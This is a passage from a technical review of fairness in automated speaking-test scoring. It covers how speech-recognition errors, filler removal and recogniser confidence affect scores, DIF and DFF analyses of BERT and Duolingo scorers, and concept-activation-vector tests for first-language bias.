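One likely reason is that a bad transcript still contains much of the information that predicts a score. Even with a quarter of its words wrong, a transcript shows roughly how much a pupil said and what it was about. This would help explain why Pearson's older test for Arizona schoolchildren agreed so well with human raters despite its high word error rate.

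Training the scoring model on faulty transcripts also helps, up to a point. Suppose a feature counts relevant words and the recogniser misses the same share $e$ of them for every speaker. The feature is then $(1-e)$ times its correct value. A regression fitted to human scores compensates with a weight $1/(1-e)$ times as large, so nobody's score changes. If the errors are erratic, the regression also shifts weight to features that they affect less.

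However, the same weight applies to everybody. If group $g$ has an error rate of $e_g$ and the average is $\bar e$, the feature's contribution to that group's scores is wrong by a factor of

$$\frac{1-e_g}{1-\bar e}$$

If every error is treated as a lost word, Kwako's figures give a factor of 0.737/0.835, or 0.88, for Vietnamese speakers and 0.909/0.835, or 1.09, for Arabic speakers. A scorer that only counted recognised words would give Arabic speakers 23% more credit than Vietnamese speakers for the same answers. Training can remove the average effect of recognition errors, but a difference between groups disappears only if the scorer relies on features that the errors don't affect. BERT apparently relied on such features, but the new TOEFL's sentence-repetition items offer much less protection because the engine counts correct words.

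### Transcripts that are better than the speech

Recognition errors can also make a speaker seem more fluent. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) points out that most large collections of transcribed speech contain edited, fluent text. Recognisers trained on them therefore learn to leave out *um* and *uh*. This makes meeting notes easier to read, but in a speaking test it removes evidence of how fluently the person speaks.

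In *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023) measured the loss on recordings from Cambridge's Linguaskill test. They used a small English version of Whisper, then trained it further on 17 hours of exact transcripts from the same test. The table shows how many words of each kind the model transcribed correctly.

| Kind of word | Spoken | Original Whisper | After further training |
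|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitations | 2,661 | 5 | 2,213 |
| Repetitions, false starts and phrases like "you know" | 2,201 | 583 | 1,935 |
| Numbers | 421 | 220 | 388 |
| Unfinished words | 358 | 0 | 55 |

The count for numbers is low because Whisper tends to write them as digits. If a transcript contains "$20", nobody can tell whether the candidate said "twenty dollars" or made the common beginner's mistake of saying "twenty dollar".

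Whisper also corrects grammar. In McGuire's recordings, one learner said "there is the uh stars", and Whisper-large-v3 transcribed it as "there are stars". By default it kept only 2.5% of the fillers *um* and *uh*. A prompt that contained "um uh" raised this to 41%, but other similar prompts made it add words nobody had said, including a YouTube-style farewell to viewers. AssemblyAI's recogniser transcribed almost as many fillers as the learners had spoken, but kept only 9 of their 40 repetitions.

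A recogniser can get an excellent published WER while removing evidence that a speaking test needs, because researchers often standardise both transcripts before comparing them. Standardisation removes hesitations and converts numbers to digits. Ma and colleagues give the example "he bought um twenty ga- games", which Whisper transcribed as "He bought um 20 games". The WER is zero after standardisation and 33% when the comparison keeps what the candidate said.

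Weaker speakers probably benefit most when a speech recognizer leaves fillers and grammar mistakes out of the transcript. According to *Beyond WER* (2026), second-language learners use fillers at more than twice the rate of native speakers. Features that measure silence in the audio can still detect some of the hesitation, but grammar features depend on the transcript. Fitting the scorer to human scores can't fix this, because changing the weights on features doesn't recover mistakes missing from the transcript.

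Tidying could also favour some accents over others. If two speakers both mistakenly say "twenty dollar" but Whisper recognises the first speaker's words more easily, it may transcribe the first as "$20" and the second as something unrelated. Only the second speaker would then lose points.

### Recogniser confidence as a pronunciation feature

Most recognisers also estimate how likely each word in the transcript is to be correct. This estimate is called confidence. Like the Duo Speaking Grader, SpeechRater uses it as a feature, and Kwako names average confidence as one of SpeechRater's most predictive features. For an answer of $N$ words, the feature is

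$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid \text{audio})$$

where $P(w_i \mid \text{audio})$ is the estimated probability of word $i$ given the recording. People who speak unclearly tend to get low values, so a regression fitted to human scores will usually give $C$ a positive weight. That weight also applies when $C$ is low only because the accent is unfamiliar to the recogniser.

Suppose listeners understand two candidates equally well and the recogniser transcribes both perfectly, but its average confidence is 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. If the scorer gives confidence a weight of 2, the second candidate scores 0.2 points lower, on a scale that may run only from 1 to 4. A check of error rates would miss this difference because both candidates have a WER of zero.

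Whether this happens in practice depends on whether recognisers have trouble with the same speech as human listeners. If they do, confidence is a reasonable measure of intelligibility. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das cite a 2026 study by Issa and colleagues that suggests they don't. It tested Whisper on non-native speakers of Egyptian Arabic and found that error rates rose with the strength of the accent, as rated by people, but were only marginally related to how easy the speech was to understand. The study measured errors rather than confidence, and in Arabic, but a recogniser with the same pattern in English would lower the scores of speakers with stronger accents.

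Software that identifies individual speech sounds has similar gaps in accuracy. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two such models on people living in the United States and found the highest error rates among non-native speakers from Asia and Latin America. Pronunciation features that rely on these models could have the same gap, even if the speech recogniser gets every word right.

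### When a recognition gap is evidence of bias

Software can detect a difference between two groups' speech without giving them different scores. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, candidates in Hong Kong had to wear surgical masks during an English test. *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (Loukina, Evanini and colleagues, 2020) compared 297 of them with 300 people who had taken the test there without masks a few months earlier. The two groups had a similar mix of first languages.

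Of 88 acoustic measurements, 38 differed significantly between people with and without masks, and a program that used the sound to classify speakers as masked or unmasked was right 78% of the time. People with masks also paused slightly more often. Yet human raters gave the two groups almost the same average score (2.97 with masks and 2.95 without), and so did SpeechRater (2.80 and 2.79). Among answers with the same human score, masks made no significant difference to SpeechRater's score.

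The comparison of scores used more than 1,100 answers per group, enough to rule out an effect much larger than about 0.05 points. The comparison of error rates used only 55 answers, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The word error rate was 27.7% with masks and 29.6% without.

The mask result doesn't apply directly to accents, because a mask mostly muffles high frequencies, while an accent changes the vowels and consonants that pronunciation features are designed to measure. Even sound differences unrelated to the speaker can affect some scorers, as recording equipment did with Duolingo's experimental scorer.

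To find out whether recognition errors cost one group points, a testing company could score the same answers twice with the same model, first from the recogniser's transcripts and then from careful human ones. For each group $g$, the effect of the errors is

$$\Delta_g = \bar S_g^{\,\text{recogniser}} - \bar S_g^{\,\text{human}}$$

where each $\bar S_g$ is the group's average score. If $\Delta_g$ is the same for everyone, the company can correct for it by adding a constant to all scores. If it is clearly lower for Vietnamese speakers than for others, the errors are costing them points relative to other candidates. A gap in WER without a gap in $\Delta_g$, which is probably what Kwako's pupils had, is a fault in the transcripts but not evidence of biased scores.

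This comparison covers only the features that come from the transcript. To check confidence and other measures of pronunciation, the company would need to ask ordinary listeners to write down what they hear. If the listeners understand a group's speech as well as anyone else's but the feature is still lower for that group, the feature is penalising accent. A lower score may be fair if the listeners miss the same words as the software.

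Both checks need several people to transcribe each recording, because human transcripts contain errors too. In the mask study, pairs of human transcripts of the same answers differed on 20% to 28% of the words, nearly as much as the recogniser's transcripts differed from the human ones.

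## Items and features compared at equal proficiency

Most comparisons so far have measured machine scores against human scores for the same speech, so they could not reveal a bias that the machine shares with the raters. A researcher can instead match people on separate evidence of their English, such as a reading test, and then compare their speaking scores. Test developers have long checked individual questions similarly for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able people from different groups get different expected scores on the same question.

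Kwako traces the interest in DIF to a movement in the 1960s to remove cultural bias from standardised tests. A reading question full of references to the Bible, for example, would be easier for Christians than for other people who read equally well. But groups can also differ in ability. In a report on its test scores, Duolingo (2025) treats the gap between two groups' averages as a combination of bias and the real difference in ability, called impact. DIF analysis tries to remove the impact.

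### How to measure DIF

The researcher first chooses a matching criterion, the measure of ability that will identify equally proficient people. The next step is to sort everyone into levels on that measure. Within each level, the researcher compares the average score of the group under study, called the focal group, with that of a reference group, which is usually the largest one. The last step is to average these differences, weighting each level by its share of the focal group, and divide by the standard deviation of the scores:

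$$z = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j \frac{n_{Fj}}{n_F}\left(\bar Y_{Fj} - \bar Y_{Rj}\right)$$

$n_{Fj}$ is the number of focal-group members at level $j$, $n_F$ is the size of the whole focal group, and $\bar Y_{Fj}$ and $\bar Y_{Rj}$ are the two groups' average scores at that level. Like the SMD in earlier sections, this is a standardized mean difference, but it compares two groups of people rather than machine scores with human scores.

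An invented example with three levels shows how the calculation works.

| Level of English | Share of focal group | Focal group's average score | Reference group's average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Middle | 30% | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| High | 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The weighted average of the differences is −0.13 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point, $z$ is −0.13. Suppose 20% of the reference group is at the low level, 30% at the middle and 50% at the high. The groups' overall averages are then 2.70 and 3.37, and most of the 0.67-point gap is impact.

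ETS and other testing organisations conventionally classify DIF as weak if $|z|$ is below 0.17, moderate from 0.17 and strong from 0.25. These thresholds classify the size of a gap but don't identify its cause. Because $z$ is an average over levels, it can also miss a question that favours a group's weaker members and penalises its stronger ones.

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure is a common alternative for questions scored only as right or wrong. It also sorts people into score levels, but it compares the groups' odds of answering correctly (*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, 2026).

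### Speaking scores of pupils with similar reading, writing and listening

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, measured DIF among the 15,000 American pupils whose answers BERT had scored from transcripts. They matched pupils by estimating each one's English from the reading, writing and listening parts of the test and sorting them into ten levels. They left out the speaking questions so that any bias in the speaking scores could not affect the matching.

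Spanish speakers were the reference group. The other nine groups were speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin, Marshallese, Mayan languages, Persian, Russian, Swahili and Vietnamese. Some of these labels cover several languages. In grades 9–12, for example, the "Hindi" group contained more speakers of Punjabi than of Hindi.

Each pupil answered three speaking questions, and in grades 9–12 the answers averaged about 12, 23 and 65 words. Kwako and colleagues added up the three human scores, calculated $z$ for each of the nine groups, and averaged the absolute values of the nine effects. The result was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.170 to 0.222), which counts as moderate. Because positive and negative effects cannot cancel in this average, chance alone would make it greater than zero, but probably only by about 0.03 to 0.05 with groups of this size. In grades 2–3 the average effect was weak,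 at about 0.11.

In the older grades, nearly all the other groups did better on the speaking questions than Spanish speakers with similar reading, writing and listening skills, a pattern the average hides. Nine comparisons with Spanish speakers may therefore mostly reflect one fact, that Spanish speakers' speaking was weaker than their other skills would predict. Among the younger pupils, however, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages did worse than similar Spanish speakers.

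BERT's scores raised the average effect of differential item functioning (DIF) in grades 9–12 by 0.025 (0.011 to 0.039). The increase was clearest on the longest question, at 0.032 (0.010 to 0.055), where BERT agreed with a human rater more closely than a second rater did. Kwako had expected a more accurate scorer to show the same amount of DIF or less.

However, greater accuracy can increase $z$ without any new bias. Random error in the scores makes their standard deviation larger, so the same gap between groups becomes a smaller $z$. Suppose that matched groups differ in the average score that raters would give them, and that the machine measures this average without any further influence from first language. Then

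$$\frac{z_{\text{machine}}}{z_{\text{human}}} = \frac{r}{\rho}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between machine and human scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters. On the longest question these were 0.885 and 0.841, which gives a ratio of 1.05. The effect in the human scores for that question was at least 0.18, so better accuracy alone would add about 0.01 or slightly more. That is part of the observed 0.032. It cannot explain the whole increase over the three questions, because on the other two BERT was no more accurate than a second rater.

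### Longer questions and an earlier pilot

Longer questions showed more DIF. The average effect of first language in human scores was larger on the longest question than on the shortest, by 0.184 in grades 9–12 and 0.053 in grades 2–3. A longer answer depends more on skills such as building sentences and connecting ideas, and reading or listening tests may be poor guides to how well someone does this aloud.

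The questions differed in topic as well as length. According to Kwako, the longest question in each age range was about science, and the medium one in grades 9–12 involved some quantitative reasoning. Each age range had only one question of each length, so the effects of length and topic cannot be separated. A pupil who had studied the topic in another country might have found the question easier than an equally good English speaker who hadn't studied it.

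In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022) found no significant differential item functioning (DIF) in a pilot with one short question from grades 2–3. They analysed 9,505 answers with a median length of 4.8 seconds and grouped pupils by the language spoken at home. BERT scored the answers from 0 to 2. More than three quarters of the human scores were 2, the top score, which left little room for differences between groups.

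The pilot used item response theory, which models the chance of each score as a function of ability. Every question has a difficulty for each step on its scale and a discrimination, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A Wald test checks whether a question's difficulty or discrimination differs between two groups. Unlike $z$, the test can detect a question that separates strong from weak speakers well in one group but poorly in another.

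The difference in difficulty between Vietnamese and Spanish speakers was close to significant, with a p-value of 0.0025 against a limit of 0.0018 after correction for 14 tests. The more common version of the same correction, with a false discovery rate of 5%, would have set the limit at 0.0036 and counted the difference as significant. Kwako and colleagues also removed 642 answers for which the speech recogniser had returned a blank transcript. Some of these recordings were silent, but in others the pupil had spoken too quietly for the software. A check for bias in a working system should include such answers, because they are among those the system handles worst. Even for short questions, the pilot is therefore weak evidence that automated scoring is fair, and Kwako and colleagues warned that longer questions and older pupils might show more bias.

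### Unfair scores or uneven skills

The gaps in the larger study could come from raters who penalised some accents. BERT's scores provide a partial test, because BERT received only transcripts and had to give identical ones the same score. If raters had scored the same words differently depending on accent, BERT's scores should have shown smaller gaps than the raters' scores. They didn't, which suggests that the gaps come mainly from what the pupils said.

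BERT's scores could still have penalised accent indirectly. If speakers of one language tend to use certain phrases, or if the recogniser makes characteristic mistakes on their speech, BERT could learn to give lower scores to transcripts with those phrases or mistakes. Kwako therefore trained BERT to predict each pupil's first language from the transcript. It predicted Spanish for nearly everyone, which makes this explanation less likely.

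This result doesn't rule out first-language bias. About half the pupils spoke Spanish, and no other language group in either age range made up more than 14%, so Spanish was the safest guess unless a transcript contained strong evidence against it. A clue too weak to identify one pupil's language can still shift the average score of hundreds of pupils. The result may also not apply to other tests, because the scoring rubrics here focused on the content of answers. A test that asks raters to judge pronunciation gives them more opportunity to penalise an accent.

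Another possibility is that the groups really differ in how their speaking compares with their other skills. A teenager who learned English mostly from textbooks may read better than they speak, while one who learned it from friends may do the opposite. Kwako lists several influences that could vary with first language, including the age at which pupils entered American schools, their families' income, and their opportunities and motivation to talk with others. Kwako could not test most of these explanations because some states don't collect this information and the others record it in different ways.

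The matching criterion can also be at fault. Weak speakers might guess some answers on reading and listening questions, but guessing is much harder in a spoken answer. Words that look alike in two languages could also matter. Kwako cites evidence that people do better on English vocabulary tests when their first language has more of these words. Spanish has many, and if they help more with reading than with speaking, Spanish speakers would seem weak at speaking compared with other pupils who read equally well, even if the raters were perfectly fair.

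Error in the matching criterion is a less convincing explanation for the older pupils' results. Such error tends to make groups with lower average ability look disadvantaged. In grades 9–12, five of the nine groups had lower average scores than Spanish speakers on that criterion. Nearly all nine did better at speaking, so at least some of those five did too.

In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 questions in American school tests of English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. If one group does worse than expected on geometry, for example, geometry questions will show DIF, but removing them would leave the mathematics test without geometry. Similarly, removing every speaking question on which Spanish speakers did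 worse than expected might remove part of what the speaking test should measure.

### Two attempts to reduce the gaps

Kwako tried two ways to reduce DIF in BERT's scores. The first was adversarial training, in which a model learns a task while also learning to discard information about group membership. The model predicted each pupil's score, gender and first language, and its training objective was

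$$L = L_{\text{score}} - \lambda_1 L_{\text{gender}} - \lambda_2 L_{\text{language}}$$

Each $L$ on the right measures the error of one prediction, and the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties. Training minimises the total, which is lowest when the model predicts scores accurately and cannot predict a pupil's group.

This made no significant difference to DIF, either overall or for any language group. Kwako suggests that BERT could hardly identify first language to begin with, so the training had little to remove. More balanced data might change that. But because the groups differed in average proficiency, the grammar and vocabulary that reveal a pupil's proficiency also give clues to first language. A model that discarded every such clue would also discard some evidence of real ability. An adversary suited to DIF would need to predict first language among pupils of equal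 proficiency.

The second method, called shrinkage, moves each score towards the one expected from the pupil's reading, writing and listening:

$$S_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,S_{\text{BERT}} + w\,S_{\text{expected}}$$

Kwako tried weights $w$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. DIF fell steadily as the weight rose and disappeared at a weight of 1, where the score no longer depends on anything the pupil said.

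Shrinkage reduces gaps whether they are fair or unfair. With a weight of 0.5, a pupil whose speaking is far better than their reading loses half the benefit. The method could still help with a question that has a known fault, such as one that rewards knowledge of mathematics. Kwako found no clear reason to use it here, because the cause of the gaps was unknown and the original scores might have been valid.

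### Features in Duolingo's pronunciation scorer

A scorer can treat groups differently in one of its features even if its final scores show no gap, because another feature may compensate. Researchers look for this with differential feature functioning (DFF), which applies the idea of DIF to a single measured feature. Cai and colleagues used it to test the exploratory pronunciation scorer that they had built at Duolingo. They fitted the regression

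$$F_i = b_0 + b_1 G_i + b_2 \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$F_i$ is the feature's value for answer $i$, and the feature here was the automatic pronunciation score. $G_i$ is 1 if the speaker belongs to the group under study and 0 otherwise, $\theta_i$ is the matching criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The regression controls for proficiency, as the levels did in the DIF calculation. If $b_1$ is zero, equally proficient people get the same average feature value whether or not they belong to the group. Cai and colleagues standardised $F$ and $\theta$, so a $b_1$ of −0.1 would mean that the group's values were on average a tenth of a standard deviation lower than those of equally proficient people outside the group.

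The effect on a candidate depends on the feature's weight in the final score. A pronunciation feature with a $b_1$ of −0.2 and a weight of 0.15 lowers the total by only 0.03 standard deviations. DFF is therefore more useful for finding a faulty feature than for measuring the unfairness of a test.

The data were 2,624 speech samples, each about 30 seconds long, from 1,312 people. Raters scored pronunciation from 1 to 6, and these ratings were both the training target and the matching criterion. Cai and colleagues also ran other automatic scorers on the same recordings and compared the results with the ratings.

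| Scorer | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| New scorer | 0.82 |
| Microsoft, prosody score | 0.77 |
| Microsoft, pronunciation score | 0.75 |
| Whisper's confidence in its transcript | 0.72 |
| New design trained on Mandarin speakers' read-aloud speech | 0.71 |
| Goodness of pronunciation, the usual measure of fit to the expected sounds | 0.66 |

Only the new scorer was trained on these raters' scores for other samples, which probably explains most of its lead. The same design did worse than Microsoft's scores when it was trained on other data. Each speaker contributed two samples, and Cai and colleagues split the data at random for training and testing. The scorer may therefore sometimes have been trained on one sample from a speaker and tested on the other, which would make it look slightly more accurate.

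The scorer showed little or no bias by gender. Besides the gap between Windows and Mac users described earlier, Cai and colleagues report a negative bias for two of 14 language groups. They compared each group with everyone else, using a threshold of p < 0.05. If the tests were independent and there were no real bias, at least two such results would still occur about 15% of the time, so this finding is weaker than it sounds.

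### How uneven data can teach a scorer a shortcut

Cai and colleagues think uneven training data caused the bias. They had about 2.5 times as much speech from Windows users as from Mac users, and the Windows users' average rating was 0.48 standard deviations lower. Because the Windows recordings were also noisier, the scorer could reduce its average error by giving noisy recordings lower scores.

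They offer a similar explanation for the language groups, using Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Bengali as their example. Speakers of these languages had an average rating about 0.14 standard deviations below everyone else's.

A rough calculation shows how much bias this mechanism could produce. Suppose a scorer can tell exactly which group a speaker belongs to and uses this information in whatever way minimises its squared error. If the scorer's correlation with the ratings within each group is $r$, then

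$$b_1 \approx \frac{1-r^2}{r}\left(\bar\theta_{\text{group}} - \bar\theta_{\text{others}}\right)$$

With $r$ at 0.82, the bias is about 0.4 times the difference in average ratings, or about −0.19 for Windows users, which is large enough to matter. Error in the human ratings would produce about −0.06 of this even if the scorer ignored audio quality. The same error could also explain part of the smaller negative gaps for the other scorers, none of which was trained on these ratings.

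For Indo-Aryan speakers, the calculation gives only about −0.05. They provided fewer than 200 of the samples, so a gap would have to be about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If theirs is one of the two groups with a significant bias, the difference in average ratings is probably not enough to explain it. Chance may have contributed, and Cai and colleagues mention the speech recogniser and the model that identifies individual sounds as possible causes.

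### Duolingo's changes to the scorer

Cai and colleagues proposed remedies including noise reduction, more balanced data, and training on recordings with simulated noise and different microphones. They wrote that the scorer's limitations would have to be addressed before it went into use.

In a later blog post, Duolingo reports that it balanced the training data across devices and language backgrounds, simulated different recording conditions, and monitored bias measures during training. It also added accented speech with estimated scores. The live test's speaking grader now includes an updated version of the scorer, which Duolingo says addresses the original's limitations. The post includes no figures for the remaining gaps between language groups or between Windows and Mac users.

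The changes are sensible but may not be enough. Equal numbers of recordings from Windows and Mac users would not remove the shortcut if Windows users still had lower ratings on average. The developers would also need to balance the ratings within each group, for example by giving more weight to recordings of highly rated Windows users. Adding simulated noise to recordings at every level of proficiency deals with this more directly, because noise then becomes a poorer clue to a low rating. If the estimated scores for accented speech come from an automatic scorer that is biased against an accent, the new model will learn the same bias.

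In its technical manual, Duolingo (2025) reports that its speaking scorer correlates with human ratings at 0.84, and that human raters correlate with each other at 0.85. Duolingo takes the similarity as a sign that the scorer weights the same aspects of speech in the same way as the raters. But a scorer could reach the same correlation by relying on different aspects, and an overall correlation is a poor test for bias against a small group. The most useful evidence would be the values of $b_1$ for the updated scorer on speakers outside its training data.

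### Why the choice of matching criterion matters

Kwako and colleagues matched pupils on their other English skills, and Cai and colleagues matched speakers on human ratings of the same recordings. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scorer. For two groups with equal reading, writing and listening skills, the table shows how the focal group's average would compare with the reference group's in four situations, assuming no random measurement error.

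| Situation | Human scores, matched on other skills | Machine scores, matched on other skills | Machine scores, matched on human speaking scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters wrongly subtract 0.3 for an accent and the machine copies them | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| The group speaks worse by 0.3 and everyone scores it correctly | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Only the machine wrongly subtracts 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
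| Only the raters wrongly subtract 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

Matching speakers on human raters' speaking scores works well when those raters are fair and the machine adds its own bias. It compares people on the skill the machine is supposed to measure, so a group that reads better than it speaks does not wrongly appear to be scored unfairly. But this method assumes the raters' scores are correct. Cai and colleagues' results are therefore evidence of how their scorer departs from the human ratings, and they cannot show whether those ratings penalised some accents.

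Matching on other skills can reveal a shared bias, but it also picks up real differences between speaking and those skills. Kwako and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing human and machine scores for the same pupils. Whatever caused the gaps in the human scores, the additional 0.025 is roughly how much BERT changed them. Error in the matching criterion also matters less in this comparison, because it affects both sets of scores almost equally.

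The TOEFL and the Duolingo English Test assess reading, writing and listening as well as speaking, so their owners have the data to use both criteria. Even together, the two criteria are not enough to distinguish the first two rows of the table, which requires other evidence, such as whether the gap disappears among people who started learning English at the same age, or whether listeners who only write down what they hear understand one group less well.

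## First language inside the scoring model, and whether it affects the score

When a scorer is a neural network, researchers can examine the numbers it calculates before producing a score. They can test whether those numbers reveal a speaker's first language, and then whether that information changes the score. It may not, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output.

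### Finding the direction of a concept

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them into a new list and passes that list to the next layer. These numbers are called activations. If a layer had only two activations, we could plot each recording as a point on graph paper. Real layers have tens or thousands, but the same geometry works in a space with that many dimensions.

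Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used this geometry in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to look for concepts in networks that classify photographs. To find stripes, for example, they ran pictures of striped things and random pictures through a network and recorded the activations at one layer. They then trained a linear classifier to find a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

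The next step is to calculate whether moving slightly in that direction would raise the network's output for a class such as "zebra". Kim and colleagues found that the direction for "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in two widely used networks, although nobody had trained either to recognise gender.

A speaking scorer produces a number instead of a class, so the question becomes whether a move along the CAV raises or lowers that number. Labroo, Qian and Knill measure this in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* with

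$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{v \cdot g_i}{\|v\|\,\|g_i\|}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the CAV, $N$ is the number of speakers, and $g_i$ is the gradient for speaker $i$, the direction in which a small change in the activations raises the score fastest. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $v$.

$B$ ranges from 0 to 2. If $B$ is 1, the directions are at right angles and a small move along the CAV leaves the score unchanged. The move tends to raise the score when $B$ is below 1 and lower it when $B$ is above 1. A value of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, and 0.52 to about 61 degrees.

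### Tests with a known answer

Kim and colleagues checked their method on networks whose behaviour they could verify. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on photographs without captions. A large fall in accuracy meant that the network had relied on the caption. The CAV results closely matched this independent check.

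Wei, Gales and Knill (2021), in *Analysing Bias in Spoken Language Assessment Using Concept Activation Vectors*, applied the method to speech scoring, using recordings from the BULATS test and a scorer with hand-made features. They planted a first-language bias in one version of the scorer, and the method recovered it. A strong bias they identified from the training data also matched the bias in separate recordings marked by experts.

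Wei and colleagues proposed the method for deciding what to investigate. First language, age, recording conditions and individual raters could all introduce bias, and collecting enough expert marks to check every one would be impractical. A testing company could look for suspicious concepts in its existing training data and collect new marks only for those. However, the method may miss weak biases even if it finds strong ones, so a concept that passes this screening may still bias scores.

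### Dutch speakers in two neural scorers

Labroo and colleagues applied the method to two newer scorers, one using BERT that receives only a transcript and one using Whisper that receives the audio and the transcript. The CAVs came from 1,657 BULATS speakers whom examiners had scored from 0 to 6, 135 of them Dutch.

A classifier that always predicted "not Dutch" would be right 92% of the time, so Labroo and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for Dutch speakers with the accuracy for everyone else. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The table also includes the sensitivity to a speaker being at CEFR level B2 or above, which ought to affect the score.

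| Scorer and layer | Activations | Balanced accuracy, Dutch | $B$, Dutch | Balanced accuracy, Gujarati | $B$, Gujarati | $B$, level B2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first hidden layer | 600 | 66.2% | 0.91 | 59.2% | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| BERT, second hidden layer | 20 | 65.6% | 0.52 | 66.4% | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Whisper, earlier layer | 2,048 | 88.5% | 0.96 | 88.9% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Whisper, later layer | 64 | 70.5% | 0.89 | 70.7% | 1.04 | 0.89 |

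Whisper's earlier layer separated Dutch speakers from the rest far better than either BERT layer did, yet its sensitivity was only 0.96. The BERT scorer's sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.52 between layers. Labroo and colleagues conclude that a scorer can encode an attribute without using it much. They suggest that the scorers differ because of their input, since accent is directly audible in a recording, while first language shows in a transcript only through words and grammar.

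Training data could also explain the difference. The ready-made Whisper scorer had been fine-tuned on the Speak & Improve recordings, so it may never have learned that Dutch candidates in BULATS tend to do well.

Of the eight first languages, only Dutch and Gujarati were recoverable in both BERT layers, so only these two have published sensitivities. The method therefore gives no result for Japanese speakers, whose machine scores were lower than expected in the older ETS data.

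### Why "Dutch" may partly mean "proficient"

The examiners gave Dutch speakers an average of 4.46 and everyone else 3.64, a gap of 0.82 points. If Dutch speakers really were better at English, a fair scorer would also give them higher scores, and this alone could push $B$ below 1.

The last hidden layer of the BERT scorer shows why. The score there is a weighted sum of 20 activations, $S = w \cdot h + b$, so the gradient is the same list of weights $w$ for every speaker. Suppose we take the CAV to be the direction from the average activations of the other speakers, $\bar h_O$, to those of the Dutch speakers, $\bar h_D$. Then

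$$\bar S_D - \bar S_O = \|w\|\,\|\bar h_D - \bar h_O\|\,(1-B)$$

The lengths on the right are positive, so $B$ must be below 1 whenever the scorer gives Dutch speakers a higher average, and above 1 for a group with a lower average. Labroo and colleagues used a classifier's direction, for which this need not hold exactly, but their results follow the same pattern. Gujarati speakers averaged 0.45 points less than everyone else, and their $B$ in this layer was 1.10.

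Proficiency could also explain most of BERT's ability to recognise Dutch speakers. The published averages imply that examiners' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. If scores are roughly normally distributed, guessing whether a candidate was Dutch from the score alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 64%, and BERT's layers reached 66%. The "Dutch" direction in BERT may therefore mostly represent good English. Whisper's 88.5% is far too high for proficiency alone to explain.

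Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such concepts entangled and point out that a CAV cannot separate a network's sensitivity to one from its sensitivity to the other. They also found that the choice of comparison examples can substantially change what a CAV represents. So a direction that separates Dutch speakers from a mixture of Gujarati, Arabic, Polish and other speakers might partly represent European languages in general.

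One remedy is to balance the examples before training the classifier. Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) did this in *Beyond Genre* so that differences in genre could not be mistaken for differences between singers. They were testing whether a singer's gender or language influenced how four audio models, including Whisper, represented musical genre. A similar check for a speaking test would compare Dutch speakers with others who have the same level of English. If $B$ stayed well below 1, real proficiency would be a much less likely explanation, and the scorer might have learned to use first language as a shortcut. Matching speakers on examiners' scores would only partly control for proficiency, because those scores contain random error.

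### How far the numbers can be trusted

The change from 0.91 to 0.52 may not reflect any increase in the Dutch direction's influence, because the two layers differ greatly in size. The cosine between two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.04 with 600 activations and 0.22 with 20. The Dutch cosines of 0.09 and 0.48 are each about 2.2 times the standard deviation for their layer. In either layer, a random direction would be at least this far from a right angle about 3% of the time.

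By the same standard, the two scorers differ less than they seem to. Whisper's cosine of 0.04 in the earlier layer is about 1.8 times the standard deviation for random directions. In its later layer, $B$ for Dutch was 0.89, almost the same as for the three proficiency levels that Labroo and colleagues tested (0.88 to 0.89). Proficiency should affect the score, so a $B$ near 1 is weak evidence that first language has no influence.

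These comparisons are rough, because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions. Kim and colleagues recommend training each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random examples, and rejecting concepts that give inconsistent results. A speech researcher could also shuffle the first-language labels, train new CAVs on them, and see how often $B$ is as far from 1 as it is with the real labels. Labroo and colleagues repeated their analysis with five random seeds and got similar values, which shows that their measure is stable but not that the angle is unusual.

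Angles also don't measure the size of the effect. To estimate how many points speakers lose because of an accent, we would need to know how far apart the groups are along the CAV and how steeply the score rises.

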